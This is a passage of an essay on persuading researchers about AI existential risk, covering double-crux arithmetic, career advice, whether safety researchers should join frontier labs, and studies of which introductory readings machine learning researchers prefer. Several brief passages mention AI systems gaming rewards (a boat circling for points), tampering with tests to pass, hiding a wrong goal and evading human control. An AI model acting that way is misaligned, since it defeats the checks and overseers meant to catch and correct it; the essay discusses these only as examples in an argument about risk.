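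Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and his reasons still differ from those of many people in the field. In a 2026 podcast interview, he told Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI ends up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he thinks it plausible enough to justify a lot of effort. A sceptic who refuted the claim that misalignment is the default would therefore not have refuted Shah's view.

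### Multiplying the steps

The 14% confused some readers. One put the chance that any particular person's safety work does good at below 1%, and another asked, "14% chance of what?" The figure is roughly the chance that all of Shlegeris's reasons for choosing his work are right, not an estimate of risk. Even that is only an approximate description, because he said his third number was more of a weighting than a probability. He also noted that the product was lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. He may have been too enthusiastic, or his list may have left out some of his reasons.

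The probability that every step in an argument holds falls quickly as steps are added. Five independent steps at 80% each give 0.8⁵, or 33%, so an argument can consist entirely of likely steps and still probably fail. People therefore have some reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about AI.

But the steps in an argument about AI are rarely independent. If AI becomes capable enough to transform the economy, it is also more likely to be capable enough to resist control. Suppose the first of five steps has a probability of 80%, and each later one is 95% likely if the earlier ones are true. The product is then 65%. If all five are always true or false together, it is 80%. Dependence can also lower the figure, if one step tends to be false when the others are true. Shlegeris correctly accounted for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, though it's hard to keep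 four assumptions in mind while estimating a fifth. Anyone who forgets the earlier steps can make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts, since ten independent steps with a probability of 80% each give only 11%.

Alternative routes to the same conclusion raise its probability. If two independent arguments each have a 33% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 55%. But routes usually share some steps. All of Shah's routes depend on Shlegeris's first two cruxes, which have a combined probability of 57%. If those two hold, and there is then a 50% chance that at least one of Shah's routes works, independently of Shlegeris's own, the total rises from 14% to about 35%. It can't exceed 57%, however many routes Shah adds. A sceptic who wants to change both men's minds should therefore argue about the first two cruxes. On the second, one commenter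 said they would change their mind based on timing alone only if someone showed that the chance of transformative AI within 50 years was below about 10%.

### How much a crux can settle

Anna and Ben have found a crux, but they don't yet know how much of their disagreement it explains. Let X be an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Each person's risk estimate should satisfy:

P(X) = P(c) × P(X | c) + P(not c) × P(X | not c)

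P(X | c) means the probability of catastrophe if c is true. Here, c is the claim that AI will take over AI research by 2040. Anna gives c a probability of 60%. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 48% if c is true and 3% if it is false, so her overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 30%. Ben gives c a probability of 10%. He puts the risk at 11% if c is true and 1% if it is false, so his overall estimate is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2%.

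Anna thinks c is six times as likely as Ben does, so they may well spend the afternoon arguing about c. The table shows what they could achieve.

| | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Ben adopts Anna's P(c) | 30% | 7% | 23 points |
| Anna adopts Ben's P(c) | 7.5% | 2% | 5.5 points |
| c proves true | 48% | 11% | 37 points |
| c proves false | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

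Anna could fully persuade Ben about c and still leave more than four fifths of the gap between their estimates. Ben would accept her view of the future of AI research but still believe that people would probably cope with it. If Ben persuaded Anna instead, most of the gap would disappear. If Anna turns out to be right about c, both estimates will rise, but they will be further apart than before.

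Even with a wider gap, c is a good crux for their original question, whether the risk is at least 5%, because both will say yes if c is true and no if it's false. But if they had been discussing a policy that only makes sense when the risk is above 20%, Ben would oppose it whether or not c was true. The same belief can be a double crux for one decision and irrelevant to another, so it helps if people agree on which decision they are discussing before they look for the crux.

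It also helps to ask for the conditional estimates early. "What would you think if I were right about this?" takes a minute to ask and might save Anna an afternoon. She would learn from Ben's answer, 11%, that his optimism depends at least as much on what happens after AI takes over research as on whether it does. But arguing only about the aftermath wouldn't change his estimate much either. If Ben adopted her 48% and kept the rest of his numbers, his estimate would rise to just under 6%. If he adopted both her 48% and her view of c, it would reach 29%. Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux, where someone would change their mind if they changed two beliefs together, but not if they changed only one. He says such cruxes are common.

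Real people don't have these numbers ready. Someone who has to produce four probabilities in a minute will make some of them up, and they may not be consistent with the risk estimate the person gave earlier. The arithmetic is still a useful check on whether the conversation is about the right thing.

### A conversation with a sceptic

Jeffrey Ladish left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he has since decided that such research is plentiful and that the field needs people who can explain it to the public. Tyre is now Palisade Research's head of strategy. The two invited people to talk with them for 30 to 60 minutes, especially people who had used ChatGPT and heard some of the arguments but didn't see how AI could take control from humanity.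 They planned to explain briefly why they were worried and then discuss whatever seemed most relevant.

*AI Safety* is an account of one of these conversations by the sceptic who took part. The sceptic had been involved in interview studies before, and liked this format better, because Ladish and Tyre put forward specific arguments and wanted to know which premises sounded plausible and which didn't. They didn't have to argue about the present, since the sceptic mostly accepted their description of it. (Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern among podcast guests.)

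Much of the conversation was about coordination. The sceptic reasoned that people have become much better at working in groups, but not exponentially better, and that AI systems might suffer from the same friction. But AI systems might also read each other's memories directly, communicate faster and share goals. The sceptic also thought that an AI with enough resources and a reliable signal of whether it was improving could probably improve itself, but that such signals are hard to get. Talking to people on Zoom would provide one, but slowly. These look like real cruxes, and researchers can investigate them, for example by measuring how much more a team of a hundred AI agents gets done than a single agent.

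Another of the sceptic's doubts looks more like a misunderstanding. The sceptic couldn't imagine a consciousness unlike a human one, and the arguments for existential risk seemed to the sceptic to depend on one. The basic argument doesn't, because a system can pursue a goal competently without being conscious, as a chess program does. If that doubt mattered to the sceptic, clearing it up would have been an easy way to make progress.

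The sceptic also admitted that they had hardly thought about the philosophical questions and so cared about what the experts agree on. The surveys of researchers may persuade someone in that position more than another argument about superintelligence would.

The sceptic was still sceptical afterwards, but they had asked for things to read and went on to work through an introduction to AGI safety by the researcher Richard Ngo, which they found even-handed. They disputed two of its claims in detail, including the claim that AI would escape many of the limits on human brains. They weren't sure how much more capable they would be if they could think a hundred times faster. The conversation didn't change the sceptic's mind, but for an hour or less it did fairly well at finding out what their doubts depended on. It was only half of a double crux, because the account doesn't mention anything that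 would have changed Ladish's or Tyre's mind. People who answer an advertisement for open-minded conversations are also probably easier to talk to than the average colleague.

### Where the method runs into trouble

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objects that beliefs about difficult subjects seldom rest on a single consideration. His own views on whether God exists, or whether Britain's top tax rate should rise, come from weighing many considerations, and losing any one of them would hardly change his conclusion. He expects cruxes to be rare on such topics and double cruxes much rarer.

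Anna and Ben's numbers show how this could happen. Anna's 30% is odds of 3 to 7 and Ben's 2% is odds of 1 to 49, so her odds are 21 times his. Disagreement about four or five separate pieces of evidence could explain the whole gap, if each piece doubles the odds of catastrophe in Anna's view and doesn't change them in Ben's. Yet if Ben came to agree with Anna about one piece, he would only move from 2% to about 4%.

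Tyre answers that such a pattern would be a strange coincidence. If fifty independent considerations mattered, each person should find some pointing one way and some the other. When nearly all of them point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob, an underlying belief is probably influencing their views on the rest, and that belief is the crux. This is a good argument when people are very far apart, as they often are about AI. But the underlying belief may be something like a general distrust of theoretical arguments, or a sense that the world usually changes slowly. Identifying such a belief would be useful, but it's hard to think of an experiment that would settle whether it's right.

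Lewis recommends copying what he has seen good philosophers do. Each person offers the considerations that matter most to them, and they discuss these in order, starting with those likely to shift someone's confidence the most. They move on when a topic stops being productive, and they don't expect to end up agreeing. CFAR gives similar advice to people who can't find a single crux. Someone with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, should say so and continue the conversation.

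People may also invent reasons on the spot. A researcher who has never thought much about existential risk will usually come up with a reason when asked why they aren't worried, and may sincerely call it a crux. In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien accepts that two people can check a supposed crux, get a clear answer and find that one of them hasn't changed their mind. He still counts this as progress, because they didn't stop at agreeing to disagree. A reader of Tyre's guide pointed out that a claim can seem like a crux in three ways. It might be the reason you formed the belief, a consequence you drew from the belief, or another result of whatever made you believe it. Refuting the claim removes the support for the belief only if the claim was the original reason. Otherwise you know that something is wrong somewhere, but your original grounds are untouched.

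Imagining the opposite answer is supposed to expose invented reasons, but people often refuse to do it. Another reader gave the example of asking someone to suppose that vaccines did cause autism, and being told that they don't. Tyre says this resistance often eases when people feel sure nobody will use the answer against them. A simpler precaution is to write down in advance what each person will conclude from either result.

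Some cruxes can't be tested, or can't be tested in time. The sceptic who spoke to Ladish and Tyre complained that few questions about existential risk have answers anyone can find out, and that some of those might be easy to answer only in hindsight. Sarah Constantin describes a similar experience in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017). She and a friend disagreed about whether their community's projects for improving reasoning were making progress. They agreed that this was the key to their wider disagreement, but they got no further, because he thought the projects were moving forward and she hadn't seen evidence that convinced her.

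A crux that can be tested soon tends to matter less. Anna and Ben may have to wait until 2040 to learn about c. They could ask instead whether AI will write a publishable research paper by 2028, but a failure in 2028 would still leave AI twelve years to succeed, so Anna would lower her estimate only a little. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposing sides carry out together. They found that one of the best cruxes due to be settled by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters.

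The method can also keep people talking when they should be reading. A reader of Sabien's handbook chapter described being in a double crux conversation that went wrong this way. The reader didn't name the topic, but compared the conversation to people who know no medicine discussing whether a surgeon is operating correctly. The participants searched their existing beliefs for something testable when they needed to study the subject. Two researchers could easily make the same mistake by arguing about how language models behave when they could run an experiment.

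It is still unclear whether the method works better than an ordinary friendly discussion. Sabien writes in his handbook chapter that it "has yet to receive formal study". He has described an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, where half the participants learned double crux and the other half learned how conversations go wrong. The double crux group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But only that group had learned to turn disagreements into specific predictions, so this habit alone could explain the difference. Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific, which suggests that someone who only remembers to keep asking "what exactly do you expect to happen?" would get much of the benefit.

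It also takes a lot of time. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a difficult conversation, and says he spends most of it dealing with defensiveness and translating what one person means into terms the other can use. He thinks most people don't learn to find double cruxes in CFAR's class of about an hour, though he can teach one person the basics in about three. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, an early discussion of why the technique hadn't caught on, observed that it had barely spread beyond people close to CFAR, who mostly learned it by word of mouth. In a half-hour coffee break with a sceptical colleague, a researcher can realistically hope to find out one thing that would change the colleague's mind and to mention one that would change their own.

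## How do direct recommendations about careers and action compare?

A direct recommendation is advice to take a specific step, such as leaving an employer. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Buck Shlegeris explained why he had chosen his job and left the students in his audience to draw conclusions about their own jobs. Someone making a direct recommendation instead starts with what the listener should do and gives as much of the argument as the listener asks for.

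People take advice like this from doctors without studying medicine first. But a doctor has treated similar patients and knows how they responded, whereas nobody has yet seen which careers help to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Andrew Critch's advice

Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, and in 2018 was helping to run an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. Raemon (2018) wrote up several conversations with him in *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. When Raemon asked what advice he had for donors, Critch talked about jobs instead. He said that anyone who had saved enough to live on for three years should quit their job, study AI full-time, figure out what to do, and do it.

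Raemon attached several conditions. The savings should be enough to live on comfortably. The person would probably need six months to two years to learn enough, and the rest of the money is there to stop them worrying about running out. They should already be good at directing their own studies, and shouldn't be in the middle of something that seems comparably important.

With the money in place, the person practises thinking in long stretches. Critch would spend half an hour working out whether a question deserved four hours, and so on up to larger blocks. He also recommended paying for taxis, food delivery or an assistant to save time. The person then learns enough statistics, calculus and linear algebra to follow new papers from companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The aim is to understand the field well enough to make informed choices, not necessarily to become an AI researcher. Next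 they write down a plan and show it to two to four people who think differently from one another. If they all agree that it makes sense, Critch takes that as evidence that it's worth carrying out.

Critch put study before action because he was short of people he could delegate to. He thought work on this scale needs a hierarchy, in which some people work on specific problems and report to others who track the bigger picture. The field's hierarchy could only be a couple of layers deep because very few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations, and more donations wouldn't have solved that. He couldn't trust someone who understood only one of these to do a complicated task well.

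He also appealed to self-interest. He expected serious changes within ten years and thought that understanding them would benefit even someone with no ambition to save the world.

Raemon's advice was gentler. Raemon suggested that someone who has never spent three hours trying to solve a complex problem do that first, then spend three hours on AI, then a weekend, and only then think about rearranging their life. Each step is a small commitment, and a person can stop after any of them. Raemon had once reacted to the urgency by becoming more and more miserable for three years, and warned readers that they were starting a marathon.

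When Raemon reposted the advice on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter objected that it would work only for people with savings, very strong motivation and the ability to work alone for a long time. The field would lose people who couldn't easily save money, people who get depressed thinking alone about the end of the world, and people who come for the interesting problems and start worrying later. Physics and machine learning don't train newcomers this way, and many of the important ideas in AI safety circulated only in conversation. The commenter also thought it unfair to ask individuals to take a risk when the benefits would go mostly to others.

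Raemon replied that Critch was advising a particular group of people and did not intend to grow the whole field this way. In Raemon's view, the time off was for understanding the problem, and nobody had to write papers alone. Mentors would be better, but there weren't enough of them, so the field needed people who could work things out for themselves.

That answers the objection about isolation fairly well, but Raemon didn't answer the one about sacrifice. Critch's appeal to self-interest might have answered it, but when another commenter asked what a self-interested person should do with this knowledge, Raemon had only tentative suggestions. These were to help prevent a catastrophe, have useful skills, own shares in the right companies and be psychologically ready for change, and few people would need to quit their jobs for those last three.

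### What career advisers recommend now

Newcomers today have more help. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people who want their work to do good. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), says people can move into work on AI risk within months. He suggests starting with eleven readings and an introductory course, then choosing between running organisations, communications or policy, and technical research. He advises newcomers to ask people at the places they'd like to work what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. He also recommends applying widely, including for fellowships, and completing a project to show employers.

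This avoids much of what the commenter disliked about Critch's advice. A newcomer can keep their job while they read, and they talk to other people from the beginning. They needn't be technical either, because many organisations say they are short of managers, accountants and people who can explain the risks to the public. Todd also has suggestions for people who don't want to change careers, such as donating or helping build political support for a pause.

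Todd argues for hurrying because AI may soon automate AI research. Forecasters he respects gave about a 10% chance of reaching that point in 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. But Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline. A senior government official already has influence to use, while a recent graduate may have more to gain from building skills.

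80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* is more insistent. It invites people who work at frontier labs, people with political or public influence, and people with relevant professional skills to get in touch, and gives each group a reason to act now. Lab employees, for example, have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Two former OpenAI employees are among those who have used such influence. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their examples show what is possible, but a reader can't tell how often it works without knowing how many others tried. Giving every group an urgent reason to act also doesn't help readers choose between the options.

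### Should worried people work at frontier labs?

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives the recommendation "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, information security and risk policy are among the best available, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs at the labs, including marketing, human resources and work that makes models more capable, except for people who trust the company enough to want it to succeed as a whole. 80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

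The question has since become more pressing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed him. In October Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that motivated reasoning had once stopped him from facing the harm his own research might do.

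The best argument for leaving is that successful safety research can help companies build more capable models. A company can't sell a model that ignores instructions, so techniques that make today's models behave also make them ready for sale, and the revenue helps pay for a more capable model. If the same techniques later fail on superintelligent systems, the researcher has brought the danger closer without making anyone safer. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out a version of this argument before rejecting its conclusion. In that version, better-behaved models also reduce the chance of a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to make people pause AI research.

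Opponents of lab work add that a few worried employees can't make a company wait while its competitors carry on. Some employees plan to stay and blow the whistle if they see something terrible, but a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. That gives them a reason to keep waiting for clearer evidence, perhaps until it is too late. New recruits may never see the evidence at all if companies show it only to senior staff.

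Joe Carlsmith (2025) gave one of the most careful arguments on the other side when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He joined to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the document describing how it should behave. He did so even though he gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future, and thinks that Anthropic has no adequate plan for building superintelligence and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

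Carlsmith tentatively believes that the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, but says his decision to work there depends instead on whether his own work does good. Labs can do some things outsiders can't, such as providing credible evidence that their own systems are dangerous, or showing the rest of the industry how to test for danger. Some of these actions help slow AI development. A pause would mostly give people more time, and somebody would still have to learn how to make AI safe.

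He also plans for the risks of joining. To protect his freedom to speak, he agreed in advance that he would need the company's approval only for writing about his work there. If he can't write as much as he wants, he'll treat that as a strong reason to leave. He intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, and to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. But he has no real solution to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers, and he accepts that his joining adds to the problem. His precautions are sensible, but most of them require him to notice that his judgment has changed, and Bengio's letter is about how hard that is.

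Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) argues on more strategic grounds against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever everyone else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he wants a backup plan in case the race continues. In that plan, safety-minded companies would use their lead to pause together, do alignment research with very advanced AI, and release superintelligence at the last moment. He thinks resignations would ruin this plan and hardly make a global pause more likely.

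A rough calculation can compare quitting an AI company with staying. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10%, and that things go well 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. If quitting raises the chance of a pause by *b* percentage points, it adds 0.4*b* points to the overall chance of a good outcome. If staying raises the chance that an unpaused race ends well by *a* points, it adds 0.9*a*. With these invented numbers, quitting is better only if *b* is more than 2.25 times *a*. But if the employee's work mainly helps the company go faster, *a* may be negative, and then quitting is better even if it doesn't make a pause more likely.

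Halberstadt argues that if you turn down a job, someone equally talented who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. 80,000 Hours doubts this, because a job offer is itself a sign that you'd do better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. If 80,000 Hours is right, turning down an offer hurts the company, which is a reason to refuse a harmful job but also to accept a useful one. The choice therefore depends on what the particular job does.

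Carlsmith's reasoning supports taking certain roles. Someone might also use Alexander's to justify helping a safety-minded company go faster, because his backup plan depends on such companies being ahead. This seems the most dangerous part of the case for staying, because employees at every lab can persuade themselves that theirs is the responsible one.

People also choose between these careers for reasons other than the arguments. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) argues that money and status pull the field towards cooperating with labs and away from putting public pressure on them. Douglas says that the largest funder of AI safety has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that young researchers compete for mentors who work at the labs. Douglas has also heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly because they expect a quick route to a job at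 a lab.

### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

An adviser has to start with the work researchers do now, since most of them aren't deciding whether to leave Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn tried this while he was a doctoral student in machine learning in Tübingen, Germany. He estimates that he had 100 to 200 conversations with academics about AI safety, counting everything from quick chats to invited talks. Most were with other doctoral students.

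At first he tried to convince people that AI safety mattered a lot and that they should consider working on it. He came to think this was a mistake. Most conversations felt like failures, because people rarely change their lives after one discussion. He was also less willing to listen to criticism, because he had assumed from the start that he was right. So he began to explain why some people work on the problem, and then to describe ways his listener could contribute.

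*Marius’ alignment pitch*, Hobbhahn's own write-up of what he usually said, contains five claims:

1. Bigger models with more data and computing power tend to perform better.
2. Powerful systems based on deep learning could become uncontrollable.
3. Researchers mostly don't understand how neural networks make decisions.
4. Any sufficiently powerful tool calls for great caution.
5. Universities, companies and governments have incentives to neglect safety.

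He recommends being open about uncertainty, including how strongly safety researchers disagree about the size of the risk. When people asked what anyone could do, he listed the current approaches and said he didn't expect any of them to solve the whole problem.

The case for existential risk depends most on the second claim, which is also the most technical, and Hobbhahn usually didn't discuss it in detail unless someone asked. A listener could therefore agree with the other four claims, which are much less controversial, without having examined the second, and it would be wrong to count that person as convinced.

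Hobbhahn then suggested how the person could move from their current topic into safety research. To people in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, he suggested studying reward design or inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. To people who worked on neural networks, he suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside the networks. He offered several options and discussed whichever interested the person most.

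He did this because doctoral students need publications, and advice to drop their current project and start on alignment isn't reasonable for someone in their position. A bridge makes it easier to act, so the listener doesn't have to accept as much first. A student who puts the risk at 1% might still think a paper on reward design was worth writing.

Most people were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn had expected, and many asked how they could help. But even those who agreed that the problem was very big rarely changed what they did, although he knows of some who entered the field because of a conversation with him. In a later review of these findings, he wrote that probably fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed their actions. By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so the figure isn't an estimate for academics.

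These are one person's impressions. He reports no systematic measure of what people believed before and after, and people who stop at a poster about AI safety are probably more interested than their colleagues. Some may just have been polite, like the strangers Krueger met at conferences. The results also weren't obviously bad. If only 3% of 150 academics changed direction, that would be four or five researchers, from conversations many of which were short.

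### How direct advice goes wrong

Direct advice can encourage deference. Raemon, who estimated that human-level AI was ten to twenty years away, admitted that an embarrassing share of that estimate came from "smart people I respect". Those people might have been copying one another, which economists call an information cascade. If nine people repeat the opinion of a tenth, a newcomer hears ten opinions but gets the evidence behind only one. Critch's advice to show a plan to several people has the same weakness if they all got their views from the same source.

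Raemon also gave Critch the benefit of the doubt because claims of Critch's that had sounded ridiculous tended to make sense after an hour or two of argument. This showed that Critch was good at winning arguments with Raemon, but not that his predictions came true.

The borrowed estimate has held up fairly well. In 2018, a commenter pointed out that the most impressive results were two years old and that progress since looked mostly incremental, and Raemon partly backed down. Eight years later, the forecasts Todd cites make ten to twenty years look reasonable or even too long. But someone who has borrowed a conclusion doesn't know what it is based on, so they can't tell which news should change their plans.

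The job market may also encourage deference. Career advisers tell applicants to form their own opinions, hold them tentatively and be ready to discuss them, and add that thoughtful disagreement can impress an employer. They also warn that different organisations may hope to hear different answers. This advice probably helps applicants get hired, but it gives newcomers a reason to agree with whichever organisation they are applying to.

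Premature commitment means taking a large step before examining the reasons for it, which makes those reasons harder to examine later. A person who has resigned and spent their savings on AI safety would find it painful to conclude that the risk was small. One reader of Critch's advice worried about people in Berkeley whose self-esteem and friendships depended on working on AI risk, and recommended studying the subject well away from them. The commenter who objected to isolation wanted nearly the opposite. High pay, which often rewards staying longer, creates a similar problem for people who join labs. 80,000 Hours advises them to keep friends outside the company and remain ready to quit. Halberstadt recommends publicly announcing, before starting, what would make you resign.

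The third common failure is relabelling existing research as safety. Hobbhahn noticed that people who asked how to contribute often cared more about making their topic sound like AI safety than about changing it much, and he admits he once did the same. The temptation is understandable for a doctoral student, who may lose a publication by switching projects but can rewrite an introduction in an afternoon. If many people do this, the field will seem to be growing while the amount of safety research stays the same.

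Sometimes the new label is accurate, though. Hobbhahn also found that academics had done a lot of useful work on robustness and interpretability without thinking of it as AI safety. A simple test is to ask which experiments the researcher has added or dropped for the sake of safety. If there are none, probably only the label has changed.

### One student, two approaches

Lena is an imaginary third-year doctoral student in reinforcement learning. She is trying to get a robot arm to learn new tasks in fewer attempts, and she needs one more paper to finish her degree. She puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 2% and has never thought it had much to do with her.

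Suppose a worried colleague looks for cruxes with Lena. Lena says that a system trained on the wrong reward will misbehave in the lab, where people will notice and correct it. The colleague mentions an example from Hobbhahn's pitch, a boat-racing game in which the AI went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, a strategy its designers hadn't intended. Lena answers that anyone watching could see the boat going in circles. That is a good answer, and the colleague learns from it that Lena would worry about a failure that looks like success. The colleague would be much less worried if such failures always showed up in testing, so whether they would is a double crux.

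They can investigate it, too. Lena could put deliberate mistakes into the robot arm's reward and see how many the usual tests catch, and whether more capable systems are better at exploiting the ones the tests miss. But nobody has suggested this to her. After two hours of conversation she may still put the risk at 2%, and on Monday she could easily go back to her old project, having gained only an interesting question.

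Suppose the colleague gives Lena direct advice instead. Critch's original recommendation doesn't apply, because she has no savings and is in the middle of a degree. He told students to take advantage of having lives already organised around thinking. An adviser following Todd's approach might suggest an introductory course and a summer fellowship. Hobbhahn would probably suggest that she write her last paper about reward design. Lena can quickly assess Hobbhahn's suggestion by asking whether her supervisor would agree, whether a good conference would publish the paper and whether she has the equipment.

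She might well say yes without having thought about existential risk. That matters little for one paper, but it would matter more if a fellowship led to a job offer from a frontier lab and she accepted because everyone she had met there seemed clever and worried. She might also keep her old project and call it "safe exploration", arguing that a robot that needs fewer attempts will have fewer accidents.

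| | Discussing cruxes | Direct recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener must accept | That the question is worth some of their time | That the step is worth what it costs them; for a large step, also that the risk is likely and that they can affect it |
| What the listener can check | Particular beliefs, where evidence exists | The cost of the step and how well it suits them, but rarely its effect on the risk |
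| Time needed | Half an hour to find one real doubt; four hours or more for a difficult disagreement | Minutes to give; anything from a weekend to several years to follow |
| Likely failures | Invented or untestable cruxes, or a good conversation that leads to nothing | Deference, premature commitment and relabelling |
| Suitable situations | The listener doubts the risk, or is considering a step that would be hard to reverse | The listener is already concerned and asks what to do, or the step is cheap and easy to reverse |

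For Lena, the best option is to combine them. The experiment that would test her crux would also suit her last paper. If the usual tests catch nearly all the mistakes she plants, she has some evidence for her optimism, but if they miss many, she has reason to reconsider her 2%. She can probably publish either result. She doesn't need a four-hour conversation before choosing this topic, but she would be wise to have one before leaving her degree for a lab, because that decision depends on many more beliefs and is much harder to undo.

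Lena is lucky that her subject, reward design, is close to the alignment problem. Someone who uses computer vision to count fish would find it harder to move into alignment research, and might do more good by donating or supporting a policy than by changing fields.

No study appears to have compared the two approaches directly. Field's experiment compared different texts, and CFAR's workshop comparison was informal and measured how well people resolved disagreements. A proper trial would randomly assign researchers to one kind of conversation or the other and look at their work a year later. It would have to be large, because few people change direction. If 2% of one group and 5% of the other did so, a trial would need nearly 600 people in each group, several times as many as Hobbhahn spoke to, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The judges would have to read the research as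 well as the titles, or they would count relabelled work as a success.

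## Should one start with extinction or with technical problems?

Lena's imaginary colleague began by telling her about a boat that went in circles collecting points. The colleague could instead have begun by saying that AI might kill everyone she knows. Both openings can lead to the same argument, but Lena has trained robots, so she can check a claim about a badly chosen reward against her own experience, which she can't do with a claim about extinction.

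One reason to open with technical problems is that researchers who distrust long chains of reasoning will still look at a failure they can reproduce. They also know the subject well enough to correct the speaker, and they don't have to accept anything about superintelligence to find the conversation interesting. Marius Hobbhahn also reported that the academics he talked to disliked alarmism.

The drawback of starting with a technical problem is that someone can accept it without accepting that AI could cause extinction. Suppose someone who trains coding models agrees that the models sometimes pass a test by tampering with it. To conclude that AI poses an existential risk, they would also have to accept that such failures become harder to detect as models become more capable, that a model with the wrong goal would have reason to hide it, and that people couldn't recover if they noticed too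 late. An hour-long discussion of tampered tests may not address any of these claims.

### What researchers liked to read

Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, ran a small pilot study on this. They paid about 28 researchers, drawn at random from the authors at three leading machine learning conferences, to go through a set of introductions to AI safety. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three scores gave this order, from most to least preferred:

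1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* (the introduction and first three posts)
2. a talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers
3. Sam Bowman's essay on why researchers who work on language should engage with safety concerns
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. a talk by Paul Christiano on current alignment research
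7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
8. a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI.

Adjacent ranks on this list don't mean much. Steinhardt's series averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The calculation treated the scores as coming from two separate groups, and comparing each reader's own two scores would have been a more sensitive test. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is more informative. Researchers preferred technical material by and for machine learning researchers.

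In their written comments, they repeatedly asked to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or on fears, and wanted the authors to be "realistic" rather than "speculative".

Gates and Burns think the texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith are great, and effective altruists tend to like them too. Gates and Burns concluded that what appeals to people already worried about AI may not work on researchers. They also concluded that the field needs more short technical primers and more lists of problems that a researcher could start on immediately.

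### Did anyone change their mind?

The pilot didn't measure whether the readings changed anyone's mind. The question about agreement doesn't make up for this, because people readily agree with a text that contains nothing they doubted. A good article about some other subject could therefore have received the highest ratings. Several people made this objection when the results came out. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Another noticed that the two texts most direct about existential risk, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were among the least popular.

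So the researchers may have objected to the conclusion more than to the presentation. If so, a gentler text is better received because it leaves the conclusion out. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field and hear the basic arguments for worrying. Gates agreed that the materials differed in content as well as style, and said there was no data on what researchers thought after each one.

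Where to start depends on whether researchers need to think about extinction to do useful alignment work. If they don't, a text that gets them interested in the technical problems is enough. If they need the larger picture to choose the right problems, the same text could attract people to work that doesn't reduce the risk. Gates called this disagreement a crux.

Gates's talk came second even though it focuses on alignment and existential risk. It reports how about a hundred researchers responded to the arguments, so it could address the audience's actual objections. Its ranking suggests that researchers will listen to someone talk about extinction if the speaker brings data and takes the counterarguments seriously. But it is only one talk, and the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet. Gates doubted that this made much difference, since participants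 generally seemed happy to be critical and their comments on the talk didn't look unusual.

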